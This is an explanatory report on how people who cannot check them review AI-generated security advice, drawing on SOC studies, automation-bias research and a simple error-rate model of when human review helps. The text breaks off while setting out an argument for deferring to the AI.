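# Human oversight of AI-generated security recommendations when the reviewer cannot check them

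## What AI recommends in security, and who has to approve it

A security recommendation is an AI system's advice on a decision about protecting computers and data, such as whether to ignore a warning, cut a machine off from the network, change a setting or install an update. Usually a person, the reviewer, has to approve the advice before it takes effect, so that wrong advice can be stopped. Many are non-expert reviewers, who can approve or refuse a recommendation but don't know enough to tell whether it is right. The problem is older than AI, since small firms have long approved whatever their IT supplier proposed, but AI systems now provide such advice cheaply and constantly.

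### Alerts, false alarms and missed threats

Much of the advice concerns alerts. Sensors on laptops, servers and networks record logins, commands and file transfers, and detection rules compare those records with patterns typical of attacks. A match raises an alert, which means only that the activity resembles an attack. In larger organisations, alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems and assesses each alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analyst: the first sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for hidden attackers and examines the traces they leave.

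Sorting alerts is hard, partly because so few of them are linked to real attacks. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's SOC for six months. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, they call telling real alerts from false ones a key challenge for analysts. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a tool that catches every attack and errs on just 1% of harmless alerts would flag the real alert and about 100 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. A tool that labels everything harmless would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, but it would miss every attack.

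A false alarm is harmless activity that a person or tool classifies as an attack. It takes an analyst's time and can interrupt legitimate work if anyone acts on it. Repeated false alarms do more harm because they lead to missed threats, which are real attacks classified as harmless. Analysts who face a steady stream of false alarms start to skim by severity score, as Ndichu and colleagues report, or write blanket rules that suppress a whole class of alerts, and attackers can use the resulting blind spots.

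The cost of a missed threat is harder to estimate. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM figure for 2024 of $4.88 million for the average data breach. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), medium and large businesses that had noticed a breach or attack reported a median cost of £30 for their most disruptive one, and only about one in twenty put it at £10,000 or more. The two figures describe different events. The British survey mostly counts phishing messages, leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, and, its statisticians warn, does not fully capture rare, extreme losses. Most lapses seem to cost next to nothing and a few cost a great deal, so a reviewer could approve bad advice for years without learning from the consequences.

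### What the advice is about

The most common recommendation is probably a verdict on an alert, either to close it as harmless or to escalate it as an attack, which means passing it to someone better able to judge it. In an incident, containment actions come next, such as isolating an infected machine or disabling an account that a thief may be using. AI systems also recommend configuration changes, which alter how a system behaves from then on, such as what a firewall lets through or whether a given alert fires. They draft detection rules too, which can flood the SOC with false alarms if they are too broad or miss attacks without anyone noticing if they are too narrow. For patches, which are updates that repair flaws in software, they advise which to apply first and whether to risk breaking something by applying them now. They also give general advice, for example to a small firm that wants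 to know what it should be doing about security.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts about large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The posts were written on three Reddit security forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 that described a use, 139 concerned sorting alerts and responding to incidents, 88 scripts and search queries, and 53 explanations and looking things up. Reddit posters are not a representative sample of the profession, and nobody can verify their job titles, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers.

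These recommendations also differ in how easily their errors are noticed. If a reviewer wrongly isolates a machine, its user will soon complain, but when a reviewer closes an alert, nothing happens whether or not the closure was correct.

### Recommending, approving, executing

Acting on an AI security recommendation involves three steps. The AI system recommends an action, the reviewer approves, rejects or escalates it, and then a person or a program carries out the decision by changing something in a real system. Products and teams combine these steps differently.

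In the posts that Nath and colleagues read, practitioners mostly used LLMs to help them think, then decided and acted themselves. Less often, a model examined incoming alerts and proposed a response that a person had to approve. One senior analyst who described such a pipeline said their team does not let the tool take actions. Only five posts described handing the thinking, deciding and acting to software. In one of them, a security chief reported a system that isolates machines, runs scans and disables suspicious accounts on its own.

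These arrangements are harder to separate than they look. Another poster's team lets an LLM assess high-volume, low-impact alerts and sends only the outliers to a human. The software closes the rest without anyone approving each one, under an arrangement that someone approved once. Switching off an alert is similar, because one decision takes effect every time the alert would have fired. That makes it a much bigger decision than closing a single alert, although both may take one click.

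Surveys differ on how widely security teams use AI. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% of practitioners say their organisations actively use AI in security, up from 50% a year earlier. The publisher, the SANS Institute (2026), sells training, not AI tools, but fourteen companies, including Google and Microsoft, sponsored the survey of 536 practitioners. ISC2 (2025), a non-profit membership body for the profession, found that only 30% of 436 security professionals were using AI tools in mid-2025, well below the SANS figure for that year. The 78% may therefore be too high. The steep rise from 50% is more reliable, because both figures come from the same survey series.

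In Bromiley's survey, 56% of respondents said their teams use generative AI to analyse logs and 51% to explain threats, while 39% described generative AI use in security tasks as informal, with no policy. Just 7% of those with AI in place called it fully autonomous. About two-thirds said AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past twelve months, though they could report only the errors they had noticed. Only 25% track what share of real threats their AI catches, so most teams don't know how many missed threats they may have approved.

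### The people who approve

Judging a recommendation can require both technical and local knowledge, and reviewers rarely have a lot of both. Technical knowledge is knowing how attacks, software and defences work in general. Local knowledge is knowing what is normal in the organisation, such as when the backups run, which suppliers log in from abroad and who works at weekends.

A junior SOC analyst is only partly trained and, if the SOC belongs to an outside provider with many customers, often knows little about the customer whose alert they are reviewing. An IT generalist who runs everything in a smaller organisation set up the backups and knows the suppliers, but may never have seen an intrusion. This lack of security skills is widespread. According to the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, 49% of businesses lack basic security skills, such as setting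 up firewalls and detecting malicious software, and 30% lack advanced ones, such as interpreting malicious code.

Software developers know their own program well, but they often know less about how an attacker would abuse it or about the network a customer runs it on. Both matter when an AI system proposes a patch.

Owners of small firms know their business but often have no technical knowledge. In interviews for the UK government survey, some said they relied on their IT provider and others on younger relatives. The owner of one very small firm had asked the grandchildren, but found their advice too in-depth. Hiring an expert does not remove the difficulty. Among British businesses that outsource some of their security, 23% told UK government researchers that they were not confident they could judge whether the provider offered value for money.

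Executives tend to be involved when a decision is expensive or disruptive, such as taking a sales system offline. They can say what an outage would cost, but usually not whether the evidence of an attack is sound. In Britain, 31% of businesses and 52% of medium-sized businesses have a board member explicitly responsible for security. When asked about explaining security to an older boss, an interviewee at a medium-sized transport firm doubted that the boss would understand.

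Whether a reviewer is a non-expert therefore depends on the alert, not on job title. A veteran analyst is a non-expert when the alert comes from a device they have never worked with. An office manager may be the best person in the building to judge whether a supplier's late-night login is normal.

### Where people ask for help

The best record of what professionals ask an AI system comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks around the clock. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 of its analysts sent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts volunteered, and could use the model through a browser page for any work as long as they didn't enter confidential data. Three researchers sorted the queries by task.

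The largest group, 950 queries or 31%, concerned commands, which are lines of text that instruct a computer to do something. Attackers often write them to hide their purpose, and an analyst typically pasted one in and asked what it did. Another 22% of queries asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code and scripts. Use was very uneven, with one analyst responsible for about 600 queries, but the order of the leading tasks stayed the same when the researchers left that person out. Apart from three interns, the participants had three to five years of experience, and they most often wanted an explanation of something in front of them.

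Only about 4% of all queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and keep the decision for themselves. That may be so, but the data are not enough to establish it. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, so it had little to base a verdict on, and the analysts presumably knew that. When it explained a command, GPT-4 also often inferred the intent behind it, pointed out suspicious behaviour and added follow-up actions. One reply summed up a command as an attempt to log in to an account without a password, which gives an analyst who cannot read the command most of a verdict, even if they didn't ask for one.

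The logs also do not record why anyone asked. Some analysts could perhaps have worked out the command themselves and wanted to save ten minutes, but others could not have, and they would have had difficulty noticing a wrong answer. The study did not measure how accurate the replies were or whether the investigations ended well. It does show that people with security training regularly ask an AI system about material they would need to understand to check its advice.

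Assistants have since moved beyond the browser page. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself. Researchers built the agent and deployed it in a working SOC while serving there as analysts. An agent can collect the evidence as well as interpret it, so the reviewer may see only the finished account.

The same situation arises outside the SOC, where fewer people are available to help. For example, a company with 60 staff has a single IT employee. Its monitoring software raises an alert every night because a large amount of data is leaving the network. The employee gives the alert to an AI assistant, which identifies the transfer as a backup and recommends switching the alert off.

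If that is correct, approval ends a nightly false alarm and frees the employee to look at other warnings. If someone is copying the company's files, approval silences the alert that would have exposed the theft, that night and every night afterwards. A large transfer in the small hours is consistent with both explanations. The opposite mistake also occurs. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners, including a SOC manager whose LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as suspected data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule.

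## What it takes to check a security recommendation

Checking a recommendation means getting evidence that would probably be different if the recommendation were wrong. Suppose an IT employee's AI assistant has identified a nightly transfer as a backup. The employee can read the assistant's explanation, look up unfamiliar words and consider whether it sounds right. They can also open the backup software's log to see whether a job ran at that hour and sent about that much data. Only opening the log is a check, because if a thief were copying the files, the log would probably not match the transfer, while the explanation would read much the same.

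Reviewers can easily mistake reading, understanding or agreeing with a recommendation for checking it, because all three take effort and usually come before checking. A reviewer has read a recommendation once they know what it proposes. They understand it if they can say what approval would do, in this case that the monitoring software will stop reporting large night-time transfers from this server, whatever causes them. Reviewers need this understanding to work out what evidence to look for, but they can also understand advice that rests on a mistake. Agreeing means finding the advice plausible given what one already believes. The employee knows that backups run at night, so the assistant's explanation seems plausible, but it would seem just as plausible on the night of a theft.

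Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose 99 in 100 transfers like this one are backups and the rest are thefts, so the odds of a backup start at 99 to 1. If the assistant produces a convincing explanation 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however carefully the employee reads the explanation. Now suppose the log matches the transfer for 98% of backups and 2% of thefts. A match has a ratio of 49 and raises the odds to about 4,850 to 1. A mismatch cuts them to about 2 to 1. A backup would still be more likely than a theft, but those odds are too low to justify switching off an alert permanently.

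A stronger check is to move the backup by two hours and see whether the transfer moves too. A thief who did not know about the change would keep to the old time.

### Technical and local knowledge

Choosing a check and interpreting its result can take both technical and local knowledge. The IT employee has the local knowledge because they set up the backup. They know when it should start, how much it should send and which storage company should receive it. Suppose they look up the transfer's destination, find that the address belongs to that storage company, and approve the advice. Large storage companies serve many customers from the same addresses, and a thief can rent an account there too, so the address could match whether the transfer was a backup or a theft. The account receiving the data would distinguish the two, but someone who has never investigated a theft may not think to check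 it.

An analyst at an outside security provider would probably think of it at once. But they would not know that the company moved its backups to Sundays last month, and might accept a large Tuesday transfer as routine. Neither person can check the recommendation alone, but a five-minute phone call between them might be enough.

AI systems often lack local knowledge. One practitioner told Thurner and colleagues that an LLM without added context lacks information about the environment an alarm came from, which is crucial for telling whether the alarm is false. About half of the 25 people they interviewed blamed made-up or mistaken output on such missing context. Thurner and colleagues warn that the interviewees, who specialize in security rather than machine learning, may have misjudged the causes. If the interviewees are right, a reviewer who knows the environment but has little technical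 knowledge can still catch some of the errors an assistant is most likely to make.

### How advice goes wrong

Some recommendations contain a false technical claim. For example, an assistant might say that a command only reads a file, when the command also deletes it. Anyone with the technical knowledge can catch this error without knowing anything about the company. A reviewer without that knowledge could ask someone who has it or run the command on a spare machine.

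Other advice is sound in general but wrong in a particular case because the AI system lacks local context. Isolating a server that shows signs of infection is usually sensible, but perhaps less so if the server is about to run payroll. An office manager could catch this error even though an outside expert might miss it.

Advice can also be correct but leave out something important. If a thief has got into an employee's mailbox, changing the password is correct. But the thief may have set up a rule that forwards incoming mail to another address, and that rule keeps working after the password changes. Similarly, a patch closes the hole an attacker used but doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a non-expert reviewer to catch, because every statement in the advice would pass a check, and the reviewer would have to know what a complete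 answer contains to notice what is missing.

Researchers at Google and University College London looked for both omissions and false claims in AI answers to everyday security questions. For each of the 450 questions in their test, HelpBench, experts listed the guidance critical to keeping the person safe and the guidance that might do harm. An automated grader then scored answers from 18 models. The models matched 82% of the experts' advice, and one in ten responses contained inaccurate advice that posed a security risk. The questions came from members of the public, who most often asked about scams, so the percentages may not hold for alerts in a security operations center. Still, a person cannot tell from an answer alone which expert advice it left out.

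### Rules that load but do not work

Many tools check AI output automatically, but whether a pass is evidence that the advice is good depends on what the tool tests. For example, intrusion-detection programs such as Snort watch network traffic and raise an alert when it matches a rule, which specifies where the traffic comes from, where it is going and what it contains. Snort will not load a rule with a syntax error, so anyone can check whether a rule is valid by loading it, but this does not test whether the rule catches the attack.

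In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) write Snort rules for several test networks. In one network, 85% and 87% of the rules from the two best models were valid, though mostly after a program returned the error messages to the model for another try. The paper also reports faulty logic in 12% of cases.

They then showed rules from one of the best models to ten people with knowledge of intrusion detection and asked whether they would adopt each rule on the network described. The participants said yes to 37.5%. The researchers had already filtered out hallucinations (made-up content) and bad explanations, so the participants saw a favourable selection.

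The participants objected to faults in the rules that were not syntax errors. One rule was labeled as detecting password guessing on a remote-login service but checked for file-sharing traffic. Another monitored port 22, a numbered channel for network traffic, when the service on that machine used port 2222. A third checked for an old file-sharing protocol on a port that carries a newer, encrypted one. A fourth seemed correct but might raise false alarms whenever one visitor had an innocent reason to send a web server many requests. A reviewer needs to know the network to spot the port 22 error, and needs technical knowledge to spot the protocol error.

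Participants also rated the effort of correcting a rejected rule as high, at an average of 4.25 out of 5. One said an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from scratch before starting. In that case, checking a draft takes about as much work as writing the rule oneself.

Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that skilled reviewers can find faults in complicated networks where less skilled ones struggle. The sample is too small to give that conclusion much support. Only four of the ten participants had at least three years' experience, and they rejected 11 of the 16 rules they judged, or 69%. If everyone judged four rules, as the percentages imply, the other six rejected 14 of 24, or 58%, and two different answers would have closed the gap. The study also relied on the participants' opinions of the rules rather than the rules' performance against recorded attacks, so nobody knows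 which rejections were right.

The written comments are better evidence. An experienced participant explained which protocol uses which channel, while one with a year's experience wrote that a rule should work fine. Newer models have since overtaken all 27 models, so the error rates probably overstate those of current systems, but a grammar check is no better than before at telling a useful rule from a useless one.

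### Fake fixes

A patch can also pass the tests the developer can see without removing the cause of the flaw. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) calls such a patch a fake fix. For example, a website might let visitors download files by name, and an attacker might reach private files by adding "../", which means "go up one folder", to the name. A patch that rejects names containing those characters will pass a test that tries "../", but an attacker who encodes the characters may still get through.

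People wrote fake fixes long before AI, sometimes by making a program return whatever answer the test expects. Biolo and colleagues suspected that AI would make fake fixes more common, since a model can produce code that resembles a repair without identifying the flaw. To find out, they use "ghost tests", which try other versions of the attack. Developers never see these tests, so neither they nor the AI can tailor a patch to pass them.

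In a pilot, eight PhD students repaired flaws taken from open-source programs, either by hand or with GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. Each method produced 16 submissions. Nine of the manual patches made the program work as intended, but two of these were fake fixes. Eight of the AI-assisted patches worked, and all eight were secure. Biolo and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but the result is very weak evidence that AI helps. If the method made no difference, two fake fixes among 32 submissions would both come from manual repair about one time in four (16/32 × 15/31 ≈ 0.24). The researchers have kept their hypothesis and plan to test it on 60 freelance developers.

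The students' feedback also revealed confusion about whether their patches were correct. A reviewer who receives a patch that has passed its tests is in a similar position. The tests check the patch against only some attacks, and only someone with technical knowledge is likely to know which ones are missing.

### Why experience may not help

In many jobs, people learn whose advice to trust by seeing how it turns out. A reviewer who closes alerts gets little of this feedback, because a missed intrusion can stay hidden for months. In March 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds began installing an update in which attackers had planted a back door, a hidden way into the customers' systems. The operation did not become public until December. By the time such an intrusion is discovered, a reviewer may have approved thousands of other recommendations, and somebody would have to trace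 the damage back to a single approval.

Software flaws can stay hidden for decades. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs on around 70% of websites. Researchers suggested in 2004 that such weaknesses could be attacked, but they could not produce a working attack. Two groups using AI did so in 2026. Anyone who dismissed the warning in 2004 would have seemed right for two decades.

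Real attacks are also rare. In the large SOC where about one alert in 10,000 was linked to an attack, an analyst who closed 50 alerts a day would see a real one about every 200 working days. Even if every mistake were discovered the next morning, the analyst would have only about one attack a year to learn from. Analysts also cannot easily experiment. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that a SOC has no safe environment for seeing what happens when the model is wrong.

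Economists call something a "credence good" if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. Car repairs can be similar, since a driver whose car now runs may never learn whether it needed the new part.

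Advice to close an alert fits this description well, but other recommendations fit it only in part. A reviewer who isolates a machine soon learns how much disruption that causes, but may not learn whether the machine was infected. If they apply a patch, they quickly find out if it breaks something, but may never find out if it leaves the vulnerability open. Darby and Karni acknowledged that the category has borderline cases, where quality becomes clear only after a long time. Many missed threats are cases of this kind.

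The comparison is weaker on motive. Darby and Karni wrote about fraud, particularly by sellers who both diagnose a fault and charge for repairing it. An AI assistant gains nothing from closing an alert. Its vendor benefits if it looks useful, and a provider paid per incident benefits from finding incidents, but most bad recommendations are presumably mistakes that benefit nobody, so rules that deter cheating would not prevent them.

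The reviewer also has resources that the patient lacks. They can often look at evidence the adviser never had, such as the backup schedule. And because an organisation approves many similar recommendations, it can pay an expert to examine a sample of them, which a patient deciding on a single appendix operation cannot do. So the term "credence good" describes security advice fairly well when the reviewer waits to see how things turn out, but less well when they look for evidence.

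### Do the people who gain most notice least?

If outcomes teach so little, a reviewer has to rely on the knowledge they already have. This leads to a worrying argument about who uses AI:

1. Only experts reliably spot errors in AI output.
2. Novices gain the most from AI.
3. People use AI most where they gain the most from it.
4. Therefore, AI is used most where its errors are least likely to be noticed.

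Some practitioners asserted the first premise in interviews with Thurner and colleagues, who say it conflicts with the view that LLMs help junior staff most. Both can be true, however, and the argument requires both. The interviews offer opinions about them but no measurements. The conclusion also depends on the third premise, which usually goes unstated.

The first premise is too strong. Someone who works in the building can often spot errors of local context more easily than a security expert who doesn't. Beginners can sometimes find even technical errors. In the detection-rule study, Di Filippo and colleagues report that people found faults regardless of experience on the smallest network, where participants judged 70% of the answers they were shown to be wrong or in need of change.

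Experts are not that reliable either. The four experienced participants each judged the same four rules and rejected 11 in total. If they had agreed on every rule, the total would have been a multiple of four, so they disagreed on at least one. Either someone was wrong or they had different standards for adopting a rule. The result is still compatible with a weaker premise, that people with technical knowledge are more likely to notice technical errors.

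The second premise depends on what counts as a gain. One security chief said that his team's record-search software now writes the searches, so he needs no technical knowledge. This saves a novice a lot of time and an expert perhaps only a little. But a novice who doesn't notice that a search is wrong gains nothing from getting it quickly, and if the first premise is true, novices will miss such errors more often than experts. A study that measured only speed would count these failures as gains.

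There is direct evidence against the third premise, at least as a claim about people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. These are experts, and few novices can be using as much. Use also depends on budgets, permission and habit, not just need.

The argument works better if it is about tasks, because it then doesn't require novices to use AI more than experts do. People of any seniority have reason to turn to AI for tasks they know little about, where they are also least able to notice a mistake. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees had more than ten years' experience and attacked systems for a living to test their defences. Faced with a log from a wireless device they had never worked with, they gave an LLM the device's manual and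 asked it to process the log. Despite their general expertise, they were a non-expert reviewer of that answer. Nobody seems to have measured how common such cases are, but the 31% of eSentire analysts' queries that concerned commands probably include many of them.

### When the model outperforms the expert

Experts can also become non-expert reviewers in their own field because the models have improved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities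 that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In security, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes AI skills that match and surpass those of human experts, and reports that Microsoft's largest-ever update addressed more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently discovered with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

Suppose a model does a job that would take a skilled person three working days. Even a reviewer with all the necessary knowledge would need three days to check the work by repeating it, and the decision may be due sooner. If the reviewer doesn't know the method the model used, more time may not be enough.

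A reviewer who is worse than a model at a task can sometimes still check the result. For two decades researchers failed to build a working attack on the suspected PHP flaws, but once one existed, a competent person could run it on a test server and see whether it worked. Claims that something exists often come with a demonstration like this. But when a model claims that something is absent, for example by reporting that a program has no more flaws or that an alert is harmless, the reviewer usually has nothing to run. They can search for what the model might have missed, but if the model is better at searching, finding nothing is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

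Models have not overtaken experts at every task. Newsroom America describes two METR tests that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance can be just as uneven within one profession. At OpenAI, AI agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

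These tests mostly concern AI research, so they don't establish which security tasks models now do better than people. Working out what malicious code does has a checkable answer and resembles the work at which models have improved fastest. Deciding whether to take the sales system offline because of that code requires judgement about the business's circumstances that day. A veteran analyst may already lack the expertise to check the model's account of the code but still be a better judge than the model of whether to shut down sales.

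## Over-trust: what it is and when human review helps

Over-trust means accepting AI output that is wrong. Even a careful reviewer will accept some bad advice if they cannot check it, so over-trust alone does not prove carelessness. In the 1990s, psychologists researching automated cockpits studied a narrower failing, in which people followed a computer's mistake despite having instruments that would expose it. They named it automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

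### Omission, commission and complacency

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Someone makes an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an analyst overlooks a stolen account because no alert fired. Someone makes a commission error by following a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An employee who switches off an alert because an AI assistant mistook a theft for a backup makes a commission error, even though the result is that nobody acts. Human approval can only prevent commission errors, because the reviewer receives nothing to approve if the AI system misses an attack entirely.

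*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that people did better in a simulated flight without a computer aid than with one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were.

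The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions on another six events, and the students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the gauges or the map showed the mistake. They did this even though they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% on average, below its actual 94%. Students without the aid did better only on the events where it failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid got 88.67 right, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

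In a second experiment, Skitka found that pairs of students made as many of these errors as students working alone, and that adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Complacency is related to automation bias, and researchers disagree about whether the two are really separate. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of both and finds that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, uses the two terms interchangeably. The difference can matter for a security reviewer, because a complacent expert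 might catch a mistake if they had no competing tasks, while a non-expert might still miss it.

For *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) screened 599 articles and reviewed 48. They describe over-reliant analysts as failing to look for information that would confirm or contradict the automation. Their remedies include tools that show their past accuracy and their confidence in each recommendation. The review surveys themes in existing research and does not measure how often analysts catch errors.

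The students could check the aid at a glance, but security reviewers can rarely check a recommendation that easily. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research in which undue trust became more likely as checking became harder.

The opposite of over-trust is appropriate reliance, not distrust. Romeo and Conti define appropriate reliance as relying on automation when it is right and not when it is wrong. This is much harder than knowing how reliable the automation is, because a reviewer may know that an AI system is wrong 5% of the time without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong.

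### When review lowers the error rate

Three numbers determine whether review reduces errors: the AI's error rate, *e*; the catch rate, *d*, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides; and the false override rate, *f*, which is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Suppose the recommendation is a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an alert is harmless. Overriding a wrong verdict then corrects it, and overriding a right verdict creates an error.

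After review, the errors that the reviewer let through make up a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all verdicts. The errors that the reviewer introduced make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review it is *e*. So review lowers the error rate only if

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The reviewer must correct more mistakes than they introduce, so more than half of their overrides must be right. Dividing both sides of the inequality by *ef* gives the required ratio, *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

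| AI error rate | Catch rate must exceed false override rate by a factor of | False override rate at which even a reviewer who catches every error does no good |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 11% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.1% |

If an AI system is wrong 5% of the time, 50 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 30. If they also override 3% of the right verdicts, they introduce 28 or 29 new errors, so the review removes only one or two overall. If they override 5% of the right verdicts, they introduce 47 or 48 and leave more errors than they found. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right verdicts to override by mistake, so its reviewer has to be better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones for the review to reduce errors.

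A reviewer who cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones overrides both equally often, so *d* equals *f*. The error rate after review is then *e* + *f*(1 − 2*e*), which is higher than *e* whenever the AI is right more than half the time and the reviewer overrides any verdicts. For example, if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer, knowing this, overrides 5% of its verdicts, the error rate rises from 5% to 9.5%.

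In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious raises both *d* and *f*. To raise *d* relative to *f*, they need better evidence or more knowledge. Telling reviewers to be sceptical can therefore increase errors.

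Skitka's figures allow a test of the inequality. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, and the students got an average of 5.64 of those right, a catch rate of 47%. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they made an average of 4.97 errors, or 5.6%, probably through slips as well as deliberate overrides. The ratio of the two rates is 8.3, above the 7.3 needed for review to help when an aid fails on 12% of events. Review helped only slightly. The students got an average of 88.67 events right, compared with 88 for someone who always followed the aid.

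The formula overstates how much reviewers help when there are more than two possible answers, because rejecting a wrong answer does not supply the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence and, in one condition, showed them its two best candidate answers. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a catch rate of 39% and a false override rate of 23%, a ratio of only 1.7. People who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer just 28.9% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who correctly rejects a bad firewall rule still needs to find a good one.

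### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

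The average covers two opposite results. The human-AI combination beat both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as a security reviewer does.

The review discusses one set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI were 69% accurate. In classifying bird photographs, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and people with the AI were 90% accurate, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a non-expert reviewer of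 security recommendations would be poor at judging when to trust them, like the people who assessed hotel reviews.

These experiments mostly involved older AI systems, but newer ones have not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed only generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers audited a sample of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments.

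The second comparison in the newer review uses only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The results also vary greatly between experiments, and none of these averages is an estimate for security work. Still, given these averages, we cannot safely assume that adding a reviewer to a good AI system improves it.

Individual exceptions show what a weaker reviewer can contribute. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which are court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement. Yet reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls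 to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their catch rate therefore exceeded their false override rate, but that alone does not establish that the gap was large enough for their review to help.

### The argument for deference

If overriding a good AI system usually makes things worse, perhaps a non-expert should never do it. The argument runs as follows:

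1. The AI system is right more often than the reviewer.
2. The reviewer cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong.
3. Therefore, each override is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.
4. Therefore, the reviewer does best by accepting everything.

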